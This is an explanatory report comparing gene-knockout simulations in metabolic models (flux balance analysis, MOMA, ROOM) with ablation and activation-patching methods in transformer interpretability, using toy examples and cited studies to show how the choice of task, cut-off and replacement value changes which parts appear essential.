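# Gene knockouts in metabolic models and ablation in neural networks: when removing a part shows that it is needed

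## What it means to knock out a gene or ablate a neural component

A gene knockout is the complete removal of a gene from an organism. Biologists knock genes out to learn which ones the organism depends on. If a bacterium cannot grow without a gene, that gene is essential, at least in the medium used for the test. For more than twenty years, biologists have also run this experiment in software by deleting the gene from a computer model of the organism's metabolism and calculating whether the organism could still grow.

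Ablation is the equivalent experiment on an artificial neural network. A researcher replaces the output of one component in a trained network with something uninformative, runs the network, and looks at how its final output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use ablation to decide which components a behaviour depends on.

Gene knockouts and neural ablations both test whether a part is needed by removing it, and both can miss parts that back each other up. If two parts can each make up for the loss of the other, removing only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither is needed. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) made this point in a study of yeast metabolism, *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*. To get around the problem, they used a method that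 had already been applied to artificial neurocontrollers, small neural networks that steer simulated agents, so the two fields shared methods before today's language models existed.

A biologist who doubts a simulated gene deletion can check it by deleting the gene in a living cell. Interpretability mostly lacks a check like this. Biologists have years of such results, but whether they count as evidence about removal experiments in general depends on which experiment on a cell corresponds to which experiment on a neural network. The obvious pairing is wrong.

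### How a metabolic model computes growth

A genome-scale metabolic model begins as a list of an organism's known metabolic reactions and the genes responsible for each one. For example, iML1515, a model of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, has 2,712 reactions (Merzbacher, Mac Aodha and Oyarzún, 2025, *Accurate prediction of gene deletion phenotypes with Flux Cone Learning*).

Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010), in *What is flux balance analysis?*, explain how to turn such a list into mathematics. The modeller writes the reactions as a grid of numbers, the stoichiometric matrix S, with one row per compound and one column per reaction. Each entry records how many molecules of the compound the reaction makes (a positive number) or uses up (a negative one). Most entries are zero, because most reactions involve only a few compounds. A second list, v, holds the fluxes, which are the rates at which the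 reactions run. Multiplying S by v gives the rate at which each compound piles up or runs down. Flux balance analysis (FBA) assumes a steady state, in which the cell uses every internal compound exactly as fast as it makes it:

Sv = 0

Many different sets of fluxes satisfy this equation, because a realistic model has more reactions than compounds and therefore more unknowns than equations. The modeller rules some of them out by setting a lower and an upper bound on the flux of each reaction. A lower bound of zero makes a reaction one-way, and the bounds on uptake reactions describe the medium. To simulate growth without oxygen, for example, the modeller sets the maximum oxygen uptake to zero.

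To choose among the patterns that remain, FBA needs a goal, and the usual goal is growth. The modeller adds an artificial "biomass reaction", which drains the raw materials for proteins, nucleic acids and lipids in the proportions that a growing cell needs. Its scaling makes its flux equal to the growth rate. What is left is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly:

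maximise Z = cᵀv, subject to Sv = 0 and Vmin ≤ v ≤ Vmax

Here c is a list of weights, with 1 for the biomass reaction and 0 for every other reaction, so Z is the growth rate. With glucose uptake capped at 18.5 millimoles per gram of dry cell mass per hour and plenty of oxygen, Orth and colleagues calculate that *E. coli* grows at a rate of 1.65 per hour, doubling about every 25 minutes. Without oxygen, the rate falls to 0.47 per hour, a doubling about every 88 minutes. Both figures agree well with measurements.

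FBA contains no enzyme kinetics, so it cannot predict concentrations, and in its basic form it ignores the regulation of genes and enzymes. The missing regulation matters for knockouts because, after a deletion, the solver finds the best flux pattern still available, even if that pattern uses an enzyme that the real cell would have left switched off. Deutscher and colleagues suspected that this was why their yeast model predicted fewer lethal deletions than laboratory screens had found.

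### From a deleted gene to a blocked reaction

The matrix S contains reactions but no genes, so simulating a gene deletion requires working out which reactions the gene affects. *BiGG* (Schellenberger, Park and colleagues, 2010), a paper on a public collection of metabolic models, describes the usual method. Each reaction has a gene-protein-reaction rule written with AND and OR. The rule joins two genes with AND if they encode subunits that an enzyme needs together, and with OR if they encode isoenzymes, which are different enzymes that can each catalyse the reaction.

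Real rules can contain redundant options. In the human model, the rule for the enzyme platelet-activating factor acetylhydrolase requires either the gene PAFAH2 alone, two other genes together, or those two plus a fourth. The third option adds nothing, because any case that meets it also meets the second. Deleting the fourth gene can therefore never block this reaction in the model, whatever the gene does in a person.

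OR rules are common. In iAF1260, an earlier *E. coli* model, 31% of reactions have more than one isoenzyme and some have seven (Machado, Herrgård and Rocha, 2016, *Stoichiometric Representation of Gene–Protein–Reaction Associations Leverages Constraint-Based Analysis*). Many enzymes also catalyse several reactions. Deleting a gene can therefore block no reactions, one, or several.

To simulate a knockout, the modeller marks the gene as absent and evaluates every rule that mentions it. If a rule comes out false, the modeller sets both flux bounds of its reaction to zero, so the reaction can carry no flux. The solver then runs the linear program again. If the new growth rate is zero or below a small cutoff, the gene counts as essential in the model. *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data* (Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues, 2023) uses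 a biomass flux of 0.001 as the cutoff.

A made-up network, small enough to solve by eye, shows the whole procedure. The cell takes up a nutrient A at no more than 10 units an hour. One step converts A into B, with the gene rule g1 OR g2. A final step turns B into biomass and needs g3. In the matrix, the row for A is 1, −1, 0 and the row for B is 0, 1, −1. At steady state, all three fluxes must therefore be equal, so the tightest of their bounds sets the maximum growth.

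| Genes deleted | Step from A to B | Step from B to biomass | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | open | 10 |
| g1 | open, through g2 | open | 10 |
| g2 | open, through g1 | open | 10 |
| g1 and g2 | blocked | open | 0 |
| g3 | open | blocked | 0 |

Deleting genes one at a time identifies only g3 as necessary for growth, because g3 is the only gene for its step. Growth needs the preceding step, from A to B, just as much, but either of two genes is enough for that step.

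The *Simulating Deletions* page in the manual for COBRApy, a software package for FBA, gives a real counterpart to the toy network. In a small *E. coli* model, the growth rate is 0.874. Deleting pfkA, one of two genes for isoenzymes in the breakdown of sugar, leaves it at 0.874. Deleting the other gene, pfkB, as well lowers it to 0.704. The model loses only about a fifth of its growth, less than the toy network did, because it still has other routes for the carbon when the reaction is gone. So a metabolic model can have two kinds of backup. One is a second enzyme for the same reaction, which somebody has to write into the rule by hand and may get wrong. The other is a detour through different reactions, which the linear program finds if the list of reactions is complete enough.

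### What a transformer computes

The networks in most ablation studies are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next.

Between input and output, each token position has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the final stream is the sum of everything the components have contributed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory, with different components using different parts of the space.

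Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier positions and copying over a transformed version of the information there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which calculates a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

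A final matrix converts the stream into one raw score per token, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences.

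A logit difference equals the difference between the logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities, because the part of the formula that all tokens share cancels, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains. A value of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. This ratio doesn't determine the correct name's absolute probability, which averaged 49%, with the rest spread over the wrong name and all other tokens.

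Some studies measure the change across all tokens, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the network's distribution over next tokens before an ablation and q is the distribution after it, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If an ablation halves the probabilities of both "Mary" and "John", the KL divergence is above zero even though the logit difference between the two names stays the same.

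### One forward pass with a component missing

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. To ablate an attention head, a researcher first runs the network normally and records the logits. The researcher then runs a second pass on the same text, but replaces the head's output with zero, an average, or its value from another input. All later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the two passes in their logits or in another measure the researcher has chosen.

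*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zero ablation as a gate. Each attention head's contribution has a multiplier, normally 1, which ablation sets to 0 at every token position. The learned parameters don't change, so removing the gate restores the original network, whereas a bacterium with a deleted gene can't be restored this way.

Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate a head's direct contribution, which is how much its own term pushes towards "Mary". Ablating the head measures its net effect, which also includes any responses from later components to their changed inputs. Some of those responses add to the damage. Others cancel part of it, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* when they removed the main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small.

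The rest of the network also stays active. This limits what a researcher can infer when copying a component's output from one run into another transfers the behaviour. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that such a result holds within the full model and does not prove that the selected heads could produce the behaviour alone.

This kind of transplant is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the second prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the first. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that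 activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

### Which experiment matches which

Wang and colleagues call their ablations "knockouts", and the word fits. Biologists knock out genes both in cells and in computer models of cells. Ablation takes place inside a computer, so it is natural to compare it to a knockout in a model.

Ablating a neural component resembles knocking out a gene in the laboratory rather than in a metabolic model, because it changes the network itself. A simulated knockout changes a written description of the cell, which may lack a reaction or contain a wrong rule. A network's weights are the whole network, so they can't misdescribe it. The counterpart of a simulated knockout must therefore be a calculation that predicts what an ablation would do and takes less compute than performing it.

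| | Metabolism | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | living cell | trained network |
| Removal from the thing itself | laboratory knockout | ablation |
| Simplified description | genome-scale metabolic model | gradient at the intact state, or a circuit |
| Predicted removal | simulated knockout | predicted ablation effect |

Ablating every component takes a lot of computation because exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes. Attribution patching is a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from the gradient, the slope of the output measure with respect to each component's activation. If M is the measure, a is the activation and δ is the change that the patch would make, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching approximates this as the slope at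 a multiplied by δ. For an ablation to zero, δ is −a. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training networks, gives the slopes for all components at once.

The shortcut approximates the measure as a straight line, but the measure is often curved. For example, suppose M = 1 − (1 − a)², where a is a single activation that equals 1 in the intact network. The slope of M at a = 1 is zero, so the predicted effect of removing the component is zero, but setting a to 0 lowers M from 1 to 0.

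Something similar happens in real networks. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates miss important components when attention has saturated or when positive and negative effects cancel in the estimate. Earlier, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient scores for connections between components with measured patching effects and found a fairly weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the second-order term, the curvature, which one further calculation can supply. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses another correction for its large-scale scoring, averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the one-number example, averaging the slope along the way from 1 to 0 recovers the true loss. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components, as in the GPT-2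 test of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, where four components accounted for 80% of the total.

A circuit, the other kind of simplified description, is a set of components that researchers think carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. If they are right, removing the heads outside the set should do little harm, and removing a head inside it should hurt the circuit about as much as it hurts the full network. The parallel with a metabolic model is looser here because the circuit is itself made by ablation. To run it, Wang and colleagues ran all of GPT-2 small with the other heads ablated.

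Ablation also differs from laboratory knockout. A cell that loses a gene goes on living and may adjust over hours and generations, whereas an ablated network is run once with fixed weights. Removing a gene has a definite meaning, since the cell no longer makes the protein, but it is less clear what removing an attention head means. Setting the head's output to zero still passes a value to later components. Wang and colleagues suspected that these components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, which would explain why their results with zeros were noisy. A network can fail after an ablation because it lost information, or because it received a value that does not occur in normal use.

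### Two ways to be wrong

A part is falsely essential if someone judges it needed when it is not, and falsely dispensable if someone judges it unneeded when it is needed. Both errors can occur in the toy network. If the real cell has an unknown isoenzyme for the last step, it grows without g3 even though the model predicts that it cannot, so g3 is falsely essential. If the real cell never switches on g2, its growth without g1 is 0 while the model predicts 10, so g1 is falsely dispensable.

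This report uses "falsely essential" and "falsely dispensable" because papers disagree on what "false positive" and "false negative" mean. Becker and Palsson (2008), in *Three factors underlying incorrect in silico predictions of essential metabolic genes*, count an essential gene as a positive, so their false positive is a falsely essential gene. Bernstein and colleagues count growth as a positive, so their false positive is a falsely dispensable gene. *Reframing gene essentiality in terms of adaptive flexibility* follows the same convention as Bernstein and colleagues. In *AtP*, false negatives are important components that the estimate missed, which matches Becker and Palsson's convention.

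A falsely essential gene is easier to catch than a falsely dispensable one. Becker and Palsson observe that one laboratory deletion is enough to expose a falsely essential gene, because the model's prediction identifies which gene to test. Falsely dispensable genes are mixed in with all the genes that really are dispensable, so finding every one requires trying to delete each gene predicted to be dispensable. Gradient estimates have the same asymmetry. A researcher can ablate the few components with high scores and discard the mistakes, but important components with low scores are mixed in with a very large number of others. *AtP* patches random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be.

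Calling something an error also requires a standard to judge it by. The standard for a simulated knockout is the laboratory result, which is itself imperfect because, as Becker and Palsson warn, a gene may resist the knockout technique without being essential. The standard for a gradient estimate is the ablation. There is no further experiment of the same kind against which to check the ablation. Its arithmetic is right, so any error is in the conclusion drawn from it. When growth stays at 10 without g1, it is correct to say that g1 is not essential, since the word refers to removing that gene alone. Concluding that the cell makes no use of g1 would be a mistake in interpreting the measurement.

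Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether simulated knockouts predict what happens in cells. Biologists have tested this many times, and for *E. coli* on glucose the best models classify over 90% of genes correctly. The second is whether ablation reveals what a neural network needs. We can't answer this from the accuracy of metabolic models, because that accuracy measures how well a model describes a cell, while ablation acts directly on the network. The third is whether the biological results apply to neural networks at all. The accuracy of simulated knockouts is most relevant to gradient estimates and circuits, which can misdescribe a network as a metabolic model can misdescribe a cell. For ablation itself, the more useful evidence comes from experiments in which biologists deleted genes from living cells, singly and in pairs, and then had to decide what the cells had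 been relying on.

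## Choosing the task, the conditions and the kind of removal

Whether a gene or an attention head is essential depends on what it is needed for. Before removing it, an experimenter has to choose the function to measure, the conditions to measure it under, the size of loss that counts as failure, and the method of removal. Both fields have several removal methods, which can give different answers. Changing any of these four choices can make an essential part count as dispensable, even though the cell or network is the same.

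### What a cell has to make, and from what

In the toy network above, a cell without g1 and g2 can't grow on nutrient A alone, but can if the medium also supplies B. A list of essential genes therefore means little without the name of the medium. Orth and Palsson (2012), in *Gap-filling analysis of the iJO1366 Escherichia coli metabolic network reconstruction*, pooled laboratory screens of *E. coli* deletion strains on more than 30 carbon sources. They counted each pairing of a gene with a medium as a separate case, giving 13,470 cases for a model with 1,366 genes. The simulated medium also has to match the real one, and the two often differ in their vitamins.

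Leaving an ingredient out of the biomass reaction also changes which genes look essential. *E. coli* needs the gene pdxH to make vitamin B6, and cells without the gene can't grow on glucose or glycerol. Orth and Palsson found that their model wrongly predicted growth without pdxH because its biomass reaction didn't include the vitamin, even though the model had the right reactions for making it.

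Modellers often disagree about which metabolites belong in the biomass reaction. Matveishina, Bartmanski and colleagues (2025), in *GEMsembler*, compared models of the same two bacteria from four sources and found different metabolites in their biomass reactions. A hand-curated model of one of the two, *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, includes biotin in this reaction but leaves out riboflavin. It therefore predicts that the bacterium needs biotin in its food and can do without riboflavin, and both predictions are wrong. Removing biotin from the reaction corrects the first prediction, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since lactic acid bacteria need biotin to make fatty acids and the corrected model does not explain where this one gets it.

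A knockout study can test a function other than growth. *Flux Balance Analysis of Mycolic Acid Pathway*, a search for tuberculosis drug targets, looks at the production of five mycolates, which are lipids in the bacterium's cell wall. It counts a gene as essential if deleting it reduces production of all five to zero or nearly zero. By this standard, a gene that the bacterium needs for growth is dispensable if the bacterium can still produce mycolates without it.

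### How little growth counts as none

A simulation can set the growth cut-off for a lethal deletion at zero. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Metabolic Network in the Hyperthermophilic Archaeon* counts a deletion as lethal only if FBA predicts no growth. Orth and Palsson used the same rule, and Bernstein and colleagues chose a cut-off close to zero, 0.001.

Laboratory experiments need a looser cutoff for "no growth", because a strain that grows slowly enough looks the same as one that doesn't grow. Matveishina and colleagues classified a mutant as not growing if its log2 fold change was below −2, meaning that its fitness was less than a quarter of the normal strain's. For their overall accuracy score, they instead ranked the mutants by the size of the growth defect, which avoids relying on a single cutoff.

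If the two cut-offs don't match, the model can look wrong when it isn't. Laboratory screens had scored eight genes for ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, as essential on minimal media, while the model predicted growth without them. Orth and Palsson rechecked the original growth measurements and found that strains lacking these genes did grow, but slowly. Both the model and the screens showed impaired growth, but only the screens' cut-off classed the genes as essential.

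### Prompts, metrics and cut-offs for a network

For a neural network, the prompts play the role that the growth medium plays in a metabolic model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that attention heads contribute significantly to the right answer on only a small share of tokens, so much of their analysis used only the 2% of tokens where a head contributed most.

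Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that the same ablation can greatly impair one task and barely affect another. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the Mary-and-John study.) In GPT-2 small, Wang ablated five induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The copying test used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The network can't predict the first block but can copy the second, so the drop in its prediction loss from the first block to the second measures how well it copies. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, measured in nats. Ablating the heads removed 60.8% of the copying score but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, which amounts to giving the correct token about 9% less probability. With a 50% cut-off,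 the five heads together are necessary for copying random strings, though they hardly matter for predicting ordinary text.

The choice of metric has a similar effect. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference on a Mary-and-John sentence from 3.56 to 0.5. "Mary" goes from about 35 times as probable as "John" to about 1.6 times, so the network has lost most of its preference. But if accuracy is measured by counting the higher-scoring name as the answer, it stays the same because "Mary" still scores higher.

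The measured effect of an ablation also depends on what the ablated network's predictions are compared with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the KL divergence to compare them with the intact network's predictions. Other studies compare them with the correct answers. If an ablation happens to fix a wrong answer from the intact network, it counts as damage under the first comparison and as an improvement under the second.

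A cut-off at zero doesn't work for ablation, since almost any ablation changes the output a little. In ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, the user sets the cut-off. As Li and Janson describe it, ACDC goes through the connections between components and drops each one whose ablation raises the loss by less than that cut-off.

Random removals give a less arbitrary basis for comparison. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five attention heads that matter most to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing them lowered the score by about 41%, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Wang removed a group of 32 heads from GPT-Neo, a small open model, and copying disappeared completely. However, removing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer eliminated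 97% of it. Without this comparison, copying would have seemed to depend on those 32 heads in particular. Wang reports the GPT-Neo result as a caveat and draws no conclusion from it.

### How a mutant cell redirects its fluxes

After a gene is deleted, a simulation still has to predict what the rest of the cell does. FBA assumes that the mutant adjusts all its remaining reactions to grow as fast as it can. *Analysis of optimality in natural and perturbed metabolic networks* (Segrè, Vitkup and Church, 2002) gives the usual justification, which is that evolution has pushed bacteria such as *E. coli* towards maximal growth. A mutant newly made in the laboratory has not undergone that selection.

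Segrè and colleagues therefore proposed minimisation of metabolic adjustment (MOMA). It assumes that the mutant stays as close as it can to the fluxes of the intact cell. If w is the list of normal fluxes and v the mutant's, MOMA solves

minimise Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)², subject to Sv = 0 and Vmin ≤ v ≤ Vmax

with the deleted reaction held at zero. A later method, regulatory on/off minimisation (ROOM), counts how many fluxes change by a significant amount and makes that number as small as possible. How far each of them moves doesn't matter.

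A small example shows how much can depend on this. A cell takes up at most 10 units of food an hour and divides them between two routes, r1 and r2, so its uptake is u = r1 + r2. The first route is more efficient, so growth is r1 + 0.6 r2. The intact cell sends all its food through r1 and grows at 10. We then delete r1.

FBA sends 10 units through r2, and growth is 6.

MOMA starts from the intact cell's values, which are 10 for uptake, 10 for r1, 0 for r2 and 10 for growth. If the mutant takes up x units, its values are x, 0, x and 0.6x. The sum of the squared changes is

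(x − 10)² + (0 − 10)² + (x − 0)² + (0.6x − 10)²

This is smallest when 2.36x = 16, so x is about 6.8 and growth is about 4.1. The mutant leaves some food unused because each extra unit through r2 moves r2 further from its normal value of zero. With a 50% cut-off, r1 is dispensable under FBA but essential under MOMA. With a cut-off at zero, it is dispensable under both.

ROOM gives a tie between an uptake of 10, which changes three of the four values (r1, r2 and growth), and an uptake of 0, which also changes three (uptake, r1 and growth). Uptakes well between these change all four. The mutant could therefore grow at 6 or not at all. *In silico prediction of metabolic trait robustness in microbial cells* adds a minimum growth rate to the constraints, and in this example even a small minimum breaks the tie in favor of growth at about 6.

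MOMA and ROOM require further choices. If the sum of squares excludes growth, MOMA gives the mutant a growth of 3. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* adds up absolute changes instead of squared ones, which makes the problem linear and, in the example, gives 6 again. ROOM needs a definition of a significant change. *In silico prediction of metabolic trait robustness in microbial cells* uses 1% plus a tiny fixed amount. *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* uses a fixed threshold that it calls arbitrary, though varying the threshold up to 25-fold changed the results only slightly.

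The normal fluxes may also not be unique, which is a more awkward problem. The review *Applications of genome-scale metabolic models to investigate microbial metabolic adaptations* notes that many flux patterns often reach the same optimum. Suppose r2 were as efficient as r1. Then every split of the 10 units would be optimal, and the solver would return one of them for no biological reason. If it sent all 10 units through r2, deleting r1 would change nothing and MOMA would give a growth of 10, but if it sent them all through r1, MOMA would give about 6.7. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* uses the optimal pattern with the smallest total flux as its reference. This narrows the options in a real model, but not in this example, where every split has the same total flux.

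Snitkin and Segre (2008) tested several prediction methods on 13 yeast deletion mutants with known fluxes. Minimal rerouting of the fluxes, as in MOMA, predicted the mutants' fluxes best, but all the methods tested got the growth phenotype of all 13 mutants right. So plain FBA, which needs no reference fluxes, may be good enough for deciding whether a gene is essential. MOMA and ROOM are better suited to predicting how badly a mutant grows or which routes it uses. *Genome-driven cell engineering review* adds that both describe a cell just after the deletion, and a strain that has had time to evolve may behave differently.

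### What to put in place of a component's output

Zero is a perfectly ordinary flux for a reaction that the cell isn't using, but a component of a neural network has no comparable off state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for it. Researchers have tried several replacements:

| Kind of ablation | What replaces the component's output |
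|---|---|
| Zero | zero |
| Mean | its average over a set of reference prompts |
| Resample | its output on another prompt, picked at random |
| Counterfactual | its output on a matched prompt that lacks the information the task needs |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least harm over the task's prompts |

Counterfactual ablation needs the most preparation. One task that Li and Janson use has prompts like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the network should complete with a later year. The matched prompt changes the first year to one ending in 01, which makes almost any continuation acceptable. Li and Janson note that reviews by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda recommended this method, but that many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt. They add that because the replacement still depends on the original prompt, it may contain some useful information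 about it.

Even "mean ablation" covers several procedures, because the average depends on which prompts are used to compute it. Wang averages over repeated random tokens when measuring copying and over ordinary text when measuring general loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered prompts from the task under study. An average over the task's prompts can still contain information that all of them share, such as that a name comes next.

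### How a replacement value does damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt a network's performance: deletion, where the network loses information it was using, and spoofing, where the replacement inserts false information. Spoofing may lead the network to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may create a combination of signals that never occurred in training, so that the network produces nonsense. Only the harm from deletion shows that the network needed the component.

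Three made-up components show the difference. P outputs 4 on every prompt, and a later neuron computes max(0, P + s − 4), where s is another signal, equal to 1. Q outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later step squares that value. R also outputs 1 and −1 equally often, but a later step passes the value on unchanged. The table shows the average squared error that each ablation causes in the final result.

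| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

R is the only component that carries information about the prompt that the later step uses. Zero ablation makes all three components look equally important. Mean ablation makes P look unimportant, but Q still looks important because its output is replaced with 0, the average of 1 and −1, which Q never produces. Resampling makes both P and Q look unimportant, but it exaggerates R's importance because it inserts the opposite answer half the time.

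Whether P is falsely essential depends on the question, because the network does fail without P's constant 4. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the varying part. The study used zero ablation both to test what happens when a head is completely gone and because the feasible versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It claims only necessity under complete removal. Wang objects to zero ablation because it also removes the constant that later components rely on, which inflates the head's importance.

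A biologist would agree with *Thinking Sparks!* on P. A cell can die without an enzyme that runs at the same rate in every condition, but holding the enzyme at its average rate would not show that the cell needs it. Zero ablation is the closest match to a gene knockout in this respect. Mean ablation is better for finding which components carry information about a particular prompt, which is the aim of most circuit research.

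### The best constant

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which is meant to remove as much of the spoofing as possible. Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the network could have done without any information from it, with everything else unchanged. Zero, mean and resample ablation all discard that information, so if one does more harm than another, the excess can't come from the missing information. The best constant always does at least as well as these three methods, because zero and the mean are constants themselves, and a random replacement is a mixture of constants, whose average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one in the mixture.

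No formula gives this constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate test prompts no longer improves.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 88.9% of the loss from counterfactual ablation. At these ratios, a component with a loss of 0.05 under optimal ablation would have a loss of about 0.45 under zero ablation, 0.28 under resampling and 0.15 under mean ablation. A researcher with a cut-off of 0.2 would keep the component if they used zero ablation or resampling, but discard it if they used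 mean ablation.

Raising the cut-off for zero ablation wouldn't solve the problem, because zero ablation also ranks the components differently. Its ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit looks. Under the older methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit and a loss about 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson suspect that the older methods overstated the hand-made circuit's loss by including damage done by the replacement values.

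Optimal ablation and FBA both estimate how well the system could do without the part. FBA readjusts every remaining flux, while optimal ablation adjusts only one constant. Both can overestimate how well the system would do, because a cell may never find the best flux pattern, and a network that lost a component would not receive a carefully chosen constant in its place. Optimal ablation's losses are low by construction, so they don't prove that it measures the right thing. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence.

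### How far the methods disagree in practice

Earlier users had already noticed that zero ablation was harsh. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task, while maintaining good performance, required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. We would expect this if some of the extra components were falsely essential.

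In larger and newer models, zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* repeated its removal of five heads with mean ablation, and the GSM8K score fell by about 36% instead of 41%, a difference within the variation between runs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy losses from the two methods in seven models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five of them, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

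In the five models with high correlations, the average activations are very close to zero, so zero and mean ablation insert almost the same value. In GPT-2 the averages are often far from zero. Much of the research on ablation methods, including Li and Janson's comparison, used GPT-2, so the case against zero ablation may be weaker for other models. But the high correlations don't show that either method is right. In the same study, mean ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random units.

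*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger gap between ablation methods in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing the neurons most important for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual ablation, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. Li and Janson had found counterfactual ablation almost as mild as optimal ablation, but here it had the largest effect, probably because a value from a matched prompt can bring the wrong answer with it, as resampling did for R. The choice of method would heavily affect a claim about how much the language tasks rely on these neurons, but it doesn't affect the study's main conclusion, because removing the neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks by less than one point in every case.

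Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look sufficient when it isn't necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used it to check circuits for low-resource languages. In one Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads and zeroing the others preserved about 70% of the full model's accuracy, but zeroing that set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same work, or that some of the zeroed heads had been interfering.

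### Direct and total effect

After choosing a replacement, a researcher can still measure either a head's direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, and the total effect is the net change in that logit after the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. Similarly, all of the growth in the toy cell with two routes went through r1, but according to FBA, removing r1 only reduced growth from 10 units to 6.

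Conversely, a head that only prepares information for later heads may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect. To find out whether the network needs a head, a researcher has to measure the total effect. The direct effect shows what the head contributed directly to the output while the network was intact.

The total effect includes one response that has little to do with the task. Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that for a head whose output reaches only the final stream,

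change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.2, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.204, so the logit rises by about 0.1. Removing the head therefore appears to improve the network, even though the head was helping.

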